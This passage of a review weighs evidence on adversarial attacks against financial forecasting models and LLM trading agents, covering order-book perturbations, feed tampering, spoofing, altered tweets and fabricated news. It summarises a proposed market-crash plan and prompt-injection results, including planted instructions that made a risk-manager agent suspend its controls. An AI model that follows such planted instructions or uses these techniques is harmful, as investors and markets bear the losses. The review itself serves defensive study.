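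| Stock | Model | Clean accuracy | Change under random orders | Change under attack | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66% | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Deep network | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Deep network | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
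| General Electric | LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Deep network | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

The random orders were worth over $2 million each time but did far less damage to the Ford and General Electric models than the chosen orders did. The attacks cost less than $1 on average before fees, because few of the orders traded and prices rose about as often as they fell.

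Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford. An attacker with $25,000 can offer about 2,800 Ford shares but only about 140 Nvidia shares, so they can adjust Nvidia's average only in coarse steps. Nvidia also had roughly a fifth of Ford's trading volume.

Guessing would be right a third of the time, so all these models were barely better than chance. Adding random orders raised the linear Nvidia model's accuracy by 3.32 points, more than its entire lead over guessing. The reported standard errors of about half a point probably understate the uncertainty, because the 10,000 test inputs for each stock come from only 240 minutes of trading. The falls in accuracy show that an attacker can steer the models' predictions, but not that the owner would lose a valuable forecast, since the models barely beat guessing before the attack.

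This attack also needs information that no trader has. It uses the correct answer, which depends on the next ten seconds, and chooses the first orders after seeing the whole minute. It requires the target model's parameters too. Goldblum and colleagues call the scenario "entirely unrealistic" and use it only to study how sensitive the models are.

### A schedule of orders prepared in advance

For a more realistic attack, they computed universal perturbations, which are fixed schedules of how many shares to place at each moment and how many levels from the best price. The attacker chooses the label that the schedule should produce, then computes the schedule from past data using a surrogate model. The table shows how often this worked for Ford, counting only inputs that the target had classified correctly and that did not already belong to the chosen class.

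| Target | Schedule made on the linear model | Schedule made on the deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Deep network | 23.75% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The attacker's orders amounted to about 1% of the shares in the book. The LSTM was the hardest model to attack directly with gradients but the easiest to fool with these schedules, which suggests gradient masking.

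These rates are better evidence of a practical weakness, since the attacker no longer needs to know the future. But the surrogate and the target were trained on the same Ford data and used the same size-weighted average as input. One test had only 341 eligible inputs, because the model was about 36% accurate and got few inputs right.

### The resemblance to spoofing

Spoofers place orders that they intend to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Suppose a trader offers 1,000 shares at $9.02 and also enters a buy order for 20,000 shares at $8.98. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The spoofer sells the 1,000 shares and cancels the buy order. Spreading the fake orders over several prices is called layering. The United States banned spoofing in 2010.

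The danger for the spoofer is that somebody accepts the fake order. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, give a formula for the expected cost, which also covers fees and the sale of any shares left over. In a simplified form,

expected profit = (increase in the chance that the real order trades) × (gain if it does) − (chance that the fake order trades) × (loss if it does).

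Suppose the spoofer gets $20 more for the 1,000 shares if the real order trades than by selling them immediately at a lower price. If the fake order raises the chance that the real order trades from 40% to 60%, it adds $4 on average. But if the fake order trades, the spoofer has to resell 20,000 shares, and a loss of one cent on each comes to $200. The spoof therefore makes money on average only if the chance of the fake order trading is below 2%. Placing the fake order further from the best price reduces that chance but also weakens its effect on other traders.

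Fabre and Challet trained a small network to predict price movements, using Bitcoin and Ether orders from the exchange Coinbase. The network predicted the greatest effect on the price for orders of at least $50,000 within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price. They estimate that 31% of large orders could have worked as spoofs. This estimate depends on the network's predictions, so it measures opportunities for spoofing and is weak evidence of how many of the orders were spoofs.

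In both the Ford and General Electric experiments, the attack orders gather at the outer edges of the visible book, where they are unlikely to trade, although nothing in the optimisation refers to spoofing. This is partly because a sell order at the highest listed price raises the size-weighted average more than an order of the same size anywhere else. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the models predict that the average will fall back after a bump. A human trader who sees a wall of new sell orders may well predict a fall too.

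The simulated attacker has no real order on the other side of the book and doesn't profit from the wrong prediction. The simulation also omits order cancellations, which make spoofing possible.

### When other traders react

Replaying historical data leaves out other traders' reactions, which a spoofer depends on. In a live market, those traders might follow the attacker's orders, fill them or ignore them, and each response would change the later snapshots.

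Results from an artificial market can also be misleading. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) describes an attack on LOBGAN, a neural network that generates orders. An agent could move the simulated price by keeping a single order at the best price, because LOBGAN sets the prices of new orders relative to the best price. According to the paper, this reveals a weakness in the simulator and does not represent a real market.

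*Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (Linna, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about real reactions. The researchers inserted 48 kinds of artificial orders, trades and cancellations into Nasdaq records and measured how a forecasting model's prediction changed. They also looked for real events of the same kinds and compared the model's average prediction after each kind with the price move that followed. The directions matched for 97.2% of the kinds, excluding those with almost no effect.

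The large orders that the model reacts to therefore tend to precede price movements. This complicates the idea of an attack, because an adversarial example requires the correct answer to stay the same, and an attacker's sell orders may cause the fall that the model predicts. Linna and colleagues do not claim to have measured cause and effect, since people who place large orders may know something that would have moved the price anyway.

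The researchers used a small order at the tenth price level as a placebo because they expected it to have almost no effect, but the size-weighted average gives that level as much weight as any other. Some of the weakness in the Ford and General Electric models may therefore come from how their inputs were calculated, and a model that gave less weight to distant orders might lose little accuracy.

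### Altering the data feed

An attacker who changes the data on its way to the model doesn't have to deal with other traders' reactions, because the market itself doesn't change. The correct answer therefore stays the same too. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) considers three such attackers: a hacker who intercepts the data between a broker and one trading program, a dishonest broker, and a hacker who has broken into a broker's systems. The last two could mislead many customers at once.

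The models read 25 one-minute records of a share's prices and trading volume and predict whether the price will be higher or lower five minutes later. Nehemya and colleagues trained three networks of different designs on data for large American companies from late 2017. They used 120 samples from three days in January 2018 to make universal perturbations, all meant to make the model predict a rise, and tested them on data from the following six weeks. The average change was about 0.02% of the share price, or three to four cents for a $141 share.

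With the perturbation, the models predicted a rise for more than 92% of the test inputs on average, including inputs for which they would have predicted a rise anyway. Each test set contained 100 rises and 100 falls, so a model with similar error rates for both would predict a rise about half the time without the perturbation. The attack therefore increased the rate from about 50% to more than 92%.

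A second measure, from a test on shares in three price ranges, supports this. The perturbations changed roughly 40% to 44% of predictions, while random changes of the same size, only a few cents, changed 16% to 18%. The paper describes these percentages as misclassified inputs, but the models were wrong about a third of the time before any changes, so the figures for random changes only make sense as changed predictions.

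The attack generally weakened over the weeks. It was least effective in the fifth week, in early February 2018, when share prices fell sharply and it was harder to make a model predict a rise.

Perturbations made on one of three networks and tried on another produced the attacker's chosen label 93% to 95% of the time for IBM and Apple shares. This is much higher than most transfer rates for images, but the networks shared their training data and the code that turned raw prices into 17 input numbers. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that the shared code explains the result. The result is good evidence about traders who use the same open-source software, but weak evidence about firms that build their own.

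The tests also used separate 25-minute windows. In a live feed, each minute's record belongs to 25 successive windows, at a different position in each, so one altered stream of prices cannot match the perturbation in all of them. An attacker could aim at a particular decision, but the published rates don't show how well the attack would control a program that makes a new prediction every minute. The 60-second schedules of orders have the same limitation.

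### Detectors, retraining and a second feed

Nehemya and colleagues tested defences under conditions that favoured the defender, who knew the exact perturbation and what share of the data it affected. One detector, which compared each input with its nearest neighbours in the training data, failed to find the altered inputs. A neural network found more of them but raised many false alarms. Both got worse over time, so a trader would have to keep retraining them.

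Adversarial retraining worked better. When altered inputs made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of attacked inputs labelled as a rise fell from over 90% to around 70%, but accuracy on unaltered data also fell, from almost 70% to slightly below 60%. A coin toss would give about 50% on both measures, so the defence removed about half of the attack's effect and about half of the model's advantage over chance. Few traders would accept that loss of accuracy for protection against an attack that may never happen.

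A simpler remedy is to buy data from several brokers and discard records that do not match. An attacker would then have to alter every feed in the same way. The extra feeds cost money, and small differences in timing can cause false mismatches, which matter most to the fastest traders. For a program that trades once every few minutes, comparing feeds seems a much better defence than retraining. It does nothing against an attacker who places real orders, because those appear correctly in every feed.

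### Moving the price itself

In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (2022), Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues attacked a small network that reads 30 days of Google share prices and decides whether to buy or sell based on the expected price two weeks later. They used the fast gradient sign method to change the daily values by up to $4.54, the average daily movement. The network's loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72, and its profit in a trading simulation fell sharply. Changing a single day by up to about $10.42 reduced profit by roughly half as much.

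These effects were measured on one network and one stock, with an attacker who had full access. The changes were also large. To make them in the real market, someone would have to move Google's price by an average day's movement repeatedly for a month. Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that other investors could push the price back. Their most striking figure, a simulated profit of $2,748 that became a loss of $915, comes from changing labels in the training data, so it is evidence about data poisoning.

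Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), in *The Black Tuesday Attack*, argue that a hostile state could use adversarial examples to crash a stock market. They propose the following steps:

1. Train a surrogate on public data to forecast an index such as the Nasdaq.
2. Work out which shares the attacker can afford to move.
3. Find small changes to those shares' prices that make the surrogate predict a steep fall.
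4. Buy and sell until the real prices match, adjusting the plan as other prices move.

If the perturbation transfers, investment firms' models will also predict a fall. The firms sell, the index drops, and the drop seems to confirm the forecast.

The paper contains no experiment. It relies mainly on the two 2021 studies of trading models for evidence that the attack is feasible, but neither study moved a market price. One added orders to a replay of past market data, and the other altered data after it had left the market. Neither used a model to forecast an index from many shares or tested whether a wrong forecast leads to sales that lower prices further. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of success is hard to estimate and that nobody can predict how long a fall would last. They answer that an attacker can keep trying until it works, which is true in principle, but every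 attempt costs money and leaves a record of trades.

If the plan did work, the model's forecast of a crash would come true. Because the model would have been right, the attack would be more like a self-fulfilling rumour than an image classifier mislabelling a panda as a gibbon. It could still do as much damage, and a more accurate model would not protect against it.

### From a wrong prediction to a profit

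The easiest way to influence a model's inputs is to place orders, which takes only an account and some capital. Altering a data feed requires a break-in or a dishonest broker. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) assumes even more access. Its attacks roughly double the slope of a modern network's 20-day share price forecasts, but they need the network's gradients, and Luszczynski proposes getting around this with malware on the victim's computer. Someone with that much control could replace the forecast directly or place orders in the victim's name, so an adversarial example would be useful mainly because it is harder to notice.

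Learning enough about the model is much harder. Unlike a bank, which at least tells applicants whether their loans are approved, a trading firm tells outsiders nothing about its predictions. An attacker who watches the market sees the orders of many firms mixed together. The attack therefore depends on transfer, which these studies tested only between models with the same inputs and training data. Zeng and colleagues also list transfer between financial models and robustness in live systems as open questions.

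There is good evidence that attacks can change these models' predictions, but the models tested were often weak, and current ones can be stronger. The model tested by Linna and colleagues has a balanced accuracy of 47.2% on three classes, where guessing would give 33.3%. *TensorLOB* (2026) reports that DeepLOB, a well-known order-book network, is 80.4% accurate at the shortest horizon, compared with 70.7% for a linear model whose other scores are exactly what it would get by always predicting the most common class. At the next horizon, DeepLOB is 64.1% accurate, and always predicting the most common class would be 62.1% accurate. Firms may have much better private models. A trader would rely more on a better model, which would make it a more valuable target, but these experiments don't show whether it would also be harder to fool.

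None of these studies shows that an attacker would make money. Placing orders cost little in the Ford and General Electric simulation, but to profit, the attacker must also trade at a better price because the victim was fooled. On 1,000 Ford shares, an improvement of one cent per share is worth $10. A large profit would need many successful attacks or much bigger trades, and both increase the risk that someone accepts the fake orders or notices the pattern. The feed attacker could buy shares before making other programs buy them, but Nehemya and colleagues did not simulate this. They measured predictions and only suggested that the resulting trades might spread through the market.

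The victim may also stop the attack without knowing what caused its losses, because a trading program can shut down when it reaches its loss limit. If someone has altered the program's feed, its orders will trade at slightly different prices from those it receives. A gap of 0.02% on one trade could pass for an ordinary delay, but a gap that always favours the same prediction would be easier to spot over hundreds of trades.

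## Trading models that read news and social media

Trading programs also read text, which anyone can publish without capital or a brokerage account. In one common design, a language model gives each headline a sentiment score, for example from −1 for very bad news to +1 for very good news. A trading rule then uses the score and a price forecast to decide whether to buy, hold or sell. In a newer design, a language-model agent reads the news alongside market data and makes the decision itself, including how many shares to trade. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that in 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts, and that two other brokers have followed.

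### Rewordings and false reports

Suppose a model gives the headline "Harlow Foods raises its profit forecast" a score of 0.8. An attacker changes "raises" to "lifts", and the score falls to −0.3. A person reads the same good news in both versions, so the altered headline is an adversarial example.

Another attacker publishes a false report that Harlow has lost its largest customer. The model scores it −0.8, and a person who believed the report would sell too. This is not an adversarial example, because −0.8 is the correct score for the text. If the model's task is to forecast the share price, the false report may well make the forecast wrong, but only outside information can show that the report is false, as with a false income on a loan application.

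Papers on financial models often describe both as adversarial attacks, although training a model to ignore rewordings does nothing against false reports.

### One altered word in a tweet

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on three networks that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. Because the attacker cannot edit other people's tweets, they quote one with a word changed, and the model reads the altered copy along with the originals.

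The attacker must choose a tweet, a word in that tweet and a near-synonym to replace the word. These are yes-or-no choices, which have no gradient. Xie and colleagues therefore allowed fractional choices during the search, such as 0.7 of one tweet and 0.3 of another. They improved the fractions with projected gradient descent and kept the largest at the end. A second method searches greedily, alternating between the choices. The table shows how often one altered tweet reversed a correct prediction.

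| Model | Random change | Gradient search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

The attacks clearly beat random changes, but they failed at least four times out of five. Altering more tweets or words helped only a little. In a trading simulation with $10,000, the altered tweets left an investor who followed Stocknet's predictions $3,200 worse off after about two years.

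The success rates count only predictions that were correct before the attack, which nobody can identify until the next day. According to Xie and colleagues, even the best models of this kind were only about 60% accurate, so a real attacker would also turn some wrong predictions into right ones. One of the researchers claims in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* that an attacker needs no access to an investor's model or data. The experiment doesn't support this, because the gradient search uses the target model itself. An outsider would need a surrogate model, and the tweet altered to fool it would also have to fool the target. The study also changed only predictions, not share prices.

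It is also unclear how many of the altered tweets kept their meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT, a widely used language model. They estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning, based on human judgements of individual substitutions and a probability calculation. They did not examine the stock tweets. In the example that Xie and colleagues print, the new word makes the end of the sentence nonsense, but the news about the company is still there.

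### Tests of sentiment classifiers

Changing single words works poorly against FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested FinBERT on three collections of financial news and social-media posts. An established word-substitution attack succeeded on 6% to 9% of the texts, while the paper's own attack succeeded on 91% to 93%. The new attack uses gradients to find a string of words that misleads the model when added to the text, then has another language model rewrite the string as fluent English. The same method cut the accuracy of one financial agent from 89% to 36%.

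The title calls these attacks "semantics-preserving", but the rewriting step aims to keep the attack effective and make the added text sound natural, which doesn't ensure that the whole passage keeps its original sentiment. If the added sentence contains good news, a person might also change their mind about the passage, and the attack would have worked by supplying false evidence. The 91% to 93% result is therefore weak evidence about adversarial examples unless people confirm that the correct label is unchanged.

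Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways that human readers cannot see. In one attack, they replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking characters from another alphabet, so that the program would fail to link the headline to the company. In the other, they added text that a web page hides from readers but a program still collects. FinBERT mishandled 99% of the headlines in the first attack and 67% in the second.

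A page with hidden text is an adversarial example if we treat the page as the input, because it looks unchanged to a person. The text extracted from it is not, since a person reading that text would also see bad news. The fault lies mainly in the software that extracts the text. Discarding hidden text and converting look-alike characters before the headline reaches the model should stop both attacks without any change to the model.

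Rizvani and colleagues also simulated a complete trading program over 14 months. Tampering with headlines on a single day reduced its cumulative return by about 3.5% on average, and its annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. The program usually stayed profitable, so its owner might not notice the tampering.

### Fabricated news and trading agents

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 benchmark is mainly about false evidence. Their agent uses GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap language model, to follow price trends in 15 US stocks. The attacker can only post text that the agent's news feed picks up. An attack counts as successful if it changes the agent's action or the number of shares.

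Fabricated information changed 62% of decisions in the main test, compared with 14% for prompt injection. False reports of specific events changed the most decisions (79%), and vague claims about market mood changed the fewest (51%). Two short reports changed the decision for all 15 stocks every time. The agent was much better at filtering out news about the wrong company, as reports written for one stock changed only 7% of decisions about another.

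The benchmark contains about 10,000 decisions, many of them repeats. The main test used a single day's market data and ran each combination of stock and text ten times, so its 6,750 attacked decisions come from 675 combinations. The repeats add little information because the agent's answers hardly vary. Its decision never changed in 150 repeats without an attack.

The gap between 62% and 14% may not apply to other agents either. One of the four kinds of prompt injection tried to misuse tools, which this agent did not have, and excluding it raises the rate for prompt injection to 16%. In another study, which tested a system with several agents, instructions planted in social-media posts succeeded slightly more often than false news articles.

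One result is hard to classify as either a rewording or a false report. For one false report about one stock, removing the signs of a credible source or of urgency cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. This small change in wording reversed the agent's decision, as in an adversarial example. But people also trust a report more when it has a source, so the agent's response to that cue is partly reasonable.

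Wang and Saxena then tried the 12 most effective reports about events on models from three companies, using three stocks. They either labelled the false item as adversarial or placed it in the feed as an ordinary headline.

| Model | Labelled | Ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

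Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune only when the label was present. The main test also used labels, so its 62% figure may be too low for real feeds. Larger models were somewhat less vulnerable. Five other strong attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. The researchers chose mostly cheap, fast models because they expect ordinary investors to use them, so these rates may not hold for the most capable current models.

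### Several agents with different roles

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. In the system that Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, analysts summarise the market and the news, researchers debate, a trader proposes an action, and a risk manager makes the final decision. The study used data on four large technology-related stocks and Bitcoin from January to March 2026. The table shows how often an attack produced the decision the attacker wanted, counting only days when the system would otherwise have decided differently.

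| Role attacked | Method | Inside access needed | Target "sell" | Target "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | False articles, 10% of the news | No | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social-media analyst | Instructions planted in 10% of posts | No | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | One debater argues for the target | Yes | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Its objective replaced | Yes | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | Instructions to suspend its controls | Yes | 95.5% | 98.9% |

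These rates do not show which role is weakest, because the attacks differ in method and access. An attacker who can give instructions to the agent that makes the final decision does not need to influence the earlier steps. This is a good reason to enforce trading limits in ordinary software, which a persuasive message cannot change. Publishing more false news had limited effect for outsiders, since the success rate for "buy" was only 30.6% even when 80% of the articles were false.

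Na and colleagues also compared four ways of combining the views of three analysts covering the market, social media and the news. The analysts could vote, revise their reports after reading each other's, pass their findings along a chain, or report to one agent that made the decision. The next table gives the success rates for false news articles.

| Model and target | Vote | Revision | Chain | One decider |
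|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, sell | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

(The last row rests on only 45 to 106 decisions per column, because Qwen usually chose "buy" without any attack.)

Voting protects the system only while the honest analysts agree. If the market analyst votes "buy" and the social-media analyst votes "hold", a false article that turns the news analyst's vote into "buy" creates a majority. With GPT-4.1, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying on 44.6% of the relevant days, close to the attack's 44.2% success rate. When the attacker misled two analysts through news or social media, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

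Wang and Saxena found that fabricated information changed 75% of a single agent's decisions, but only 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator that advised the trader. The rate was 28% for a chain of agents and 74% for a debate among equals. The aggregator design resembles the one-decider system of Na and colleagues, which did badly with Qwen when the target was "buy". The two studies measure success differently, but together they suggest that a good result for one arrangement may not hold with a different model.

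A system that ignores dramatic unconfirmed reports may also ignore true ones. An investor would need to know how often this happens, and the 9% doesn't measure it. Wang and Saxena tested the aggregator on ordinary news for eight stocks, only one of which led to a trade, but they did not test it on genuine breaking news.

### From a changed decision to a loss

An attack can change many decisions without costing the victim much. Na and colleagues calculated how changing one day's decision would affect a $100,000 portfolio that could hold shares but not bet on a fall. The attacks on the risk manager changed 97.2% of decisions, but the average loss was $43 and the typical successful attack caused no loss. For example, switching from "hold" to "sell" makes no difference if the portfolio has no shares.

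Repeated attacks can do more damage. With GPT-4.1 and voting, the system beat holding the assets by 12.27 percentage points without an attack, but by only 0.27 points when the attacker kept planting false news. These simulations leave out trading costs.

In the two-month simulation by Wang and Saxena, the agent put about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power into each trade that the attacker induced. Repeatedly pushing it to buy left it $1,309 richer on average than without the attack, because the shares it bought mostly rose. Pushing it to sell cost it $309. The attacker did not control prices and could profit only by trading too, which takes capital.

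A position limit would reduce the damage even if a false report went undetected. If ordinary software capped each trade at 5% of buying power, the report could trigger a trade of at most $1,000 instead of $16,000. The agent's existing settings also mattered in a smaller test, where attacks changed 70% of decisions in an aggressive trading mode but 28% in a conservative one.

Both simulations replay historical prices, so other traders never respond. In a real market, some would trade on a false report, as happened briefly after a false news tweet in 2013, while others would check it and buy from those who were selling. An agent could also take it as a reason to doubt a report of a disaster if the price has not moved several minutes after the report became public. The agent Wang and Saxena tested saw only daily prices, so it could not make this comparison.

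We also don't know how well the agents would handle conflicting news. In a test on three stocks, a single false report succeeded every time, even among up to 240 other headlines, but those headlines were about the economy in general and none denied the false claim. Wang and Saxena suggest requiring confirmation from independent sources before a large trade, which seems sensible, but they did not test it. Waiting for confirmation would also reduce the speed that makes news trading profitable.

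### Many agents, one feed

If thousands of agents read the same feed, one false report could make them all trade in the same direction at once. Wang and Saxena argue that this is likely, because the agents would also be built on the same few models. Their results support the argument for identical agents, since a report that misleads one copy will nearly always mislead another with the same data and settings.

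The evidence for different agents is weaker. In the vendor test, ordinary-looking false headlines succeeded against the four models 60%, 70%, 72% and 46% of the time. All four would fail together in about 14% of cases if their failures were independent, and in 46% if the failures overlapped as much as possible. The published averages are consistent with both figures, so they do not show how much the models' errors overlap. Agents may also hold different shares and follow different instructions. The agent that Wang and Saxena tested did not change its decision when it already owned the stock, because it was going to sell anyway.

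The orders caused by a shared error also have to be large enough to move a price. A thousand agents like Wang and Saxena's would together place orders worth about $16 million. That is little for a company whose shares trade in the billions of dollars a day, but it could move the price of a smaller company's shares. Wang and Saxena did not simulate the agents' effect on prices or estimate how many agents it would take to start a chain of further sales.

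## Recorded cases, existing controls and regulation

There is no publicly confirmed case in which an optimised perturbation caused a financial loss. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident, in finance or elsewhere, that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. Their search dates from about 2022 and covered a single database, so it can't rule out later or unreported cases.

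The nearest known case is a tax fraud in China, listed in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) discuss it and three other cases in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. In 2018 two fraudsters took high-definition photographs of other people and used a deepfake app to turn them into lifelike moving faces. A modified phone fed these images to a face-recognition system, bypassing the camera. The fraudsters used the resulting identities for a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. The attack fooled a learned model, but Eykholt and colleagues call it "more of a brute-force attack" because the app let the fraudsters try as often as they liked. They impersonated people, and nothing suggests that they computed a perturbation.

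Researchers, not criminals, were behind the other three cases. Some found the code of the face-recognition company Clearview AI on a misconfigured server, others trained a surrogate model on scores that Proofpoint's email filter had attached to messages, and a team at Kaspersky attacked its own company's malware detector.

### Manipulation on record

Criminals do alter inputs to get past learned models, usually by simple means. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 the detector gave inconclusive scores to some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of them were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found old tricks such as blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. Like the edited spam of 2004, these pages still served their purpose after the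 changes. We know that the detector could not classify them confidently only because the company shared its scores.

Spoofing has led to much larger penalties. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, whose program placed large orders in futures markets and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. He had made about $1.4 million in under three months. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in metals and Treasury markets. Rival firms' programs probably reacted to many of these orders, but the cases don't establish whether those programs had learned from data or followed fixed rules. The offence depends on what the spoofer intended, so prosecutors don't need to examine how the victim's software worked.

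Spoofing also played a disputed part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official US investigation that year traced the crash to a fund that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When fast traders began passing contracts back and forth, the volume rose and the program sold faster, without anyone having to deceive it.

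In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. His fake sell orders may have made the market more fragile, but the 2010 investigation had explained the crash without them. There is no public evidence that the orders fooled a learned model.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by about 1% in response, and S&P 500 companies briefly lost some $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered within minutes, once it was clear that the report was false. Many people suspected that programs that read the news had driven the fall, and its speed fits that suspicion, but people were selling too, and no public record separates their orders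 from those of the programs. Even if a language model triggered some of the sales, it had read the message correctly, so the tweet was not an adversarial example.

### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build or protect AI systems might reveal attacks that never reach the news. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, including two banks. Ten organisations said data poisoning would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with malware and fraudulent emails. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

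Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but many of the descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems such as stolen data. Only three described evasion. One involved job seekers who adapted their applications to an automated system. The other two involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the practitioners doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Another practitioner described users who tried different comments to learn what triggered a spam filter, then shared the results.

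A larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and submit. It measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack in 4.1% of cases. The share rose to 34.6% if the attacker didn't need to see the model. But 36.5% of practitioners allowed outsiders no queries, and about 16% allowed fewer than 100. Most of the published black-box attacks in the paper's comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. About 16% set no limit, so attackers could use the published methods freely on those practitioners' systems.

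These surveys contain little information about finance. About 5% of the participants in each of the two larger surveys, roughly 20 people in total, worked in finance or insurance. Most volunteers came through online communities and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole. In the most recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned only 12 professionals and found more concern about such attacks among those with a background in security.

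Real attackers may also have little reason to compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to evade hidden detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of the leading teams, the third-place team was the first to submit its solution and the winner was the last. A criminal who pays for time might prefer the third-place team's approach, yet of 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three included any cost in money.

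### Could such attacks go unnoticed?

Despite titling their paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. They call for forensic methods that could detect this. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on their models.

The objection is particularly strong for payment fraud. When a fraudulent payment gets past a bank's model, the bank records the loss as fraud but may never investigate why the model approved the payment. An attacker who works by trial and error leaves a series of similar refused payments, but one who prepares the payment on a surrogate model may leave only a single approved payment, which looks like any other fraud the model missed. Banks also have little incentive to publish their models' weaknesses.

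How much we can infer from the lack of recorded cases therefore depends on how often an attack would become public. If banks recognised and reported one successful attack in 100, there would be a 37% chance that none had become public after 100 attacks, and a chance of about one in 23,000 after 1,000. On that assumption, the lack of cases is strong evidence against thousands of attacks but weak evidence against a few dozen. If banks reported only one in 10,000, probably none of 1,000 attacks would have become public.

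An attack that moved a whole market would be harder to miss, because the price change would be public and investigators could examine the orders. But they might still classify the attack as spoofing or a false report without finding out how the attacker had designed it.

### Controls an attacker would meet

Financial firms already have controls against fraud, errors and manipulation. Most were not designed for adversarial examples, but they can still stop an attack that fools the model. The table matches these controls to the five premises of a profitable attack.

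| Control | How it works | Premise it weakens | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and position limits | Software blocks trades above a set size or at an implausible price | The attack earns more than it costs | Many small trades |
| Circuit breakers | An exchange pauses trading after a large price move | The attack earns more than it costs; nobody stops it first | Smaller moves |
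| Market surveillance | Exchanges and regulators search order records for suspicious patterns | Nobody stops the attack first; fines also reduce the expected profit | Attacks that finish before anyone investigates |
| Manual review | Staff examine unusual applications or payments | Nobody stops the attack first | Cases that the model approves without referring them to staff |
| Identity and document checks | The bank confirms who is applying and what they claim | The attacker can influence the inputs and learn about the model through repeated attempts | Stolen identities and convincing forgeries |
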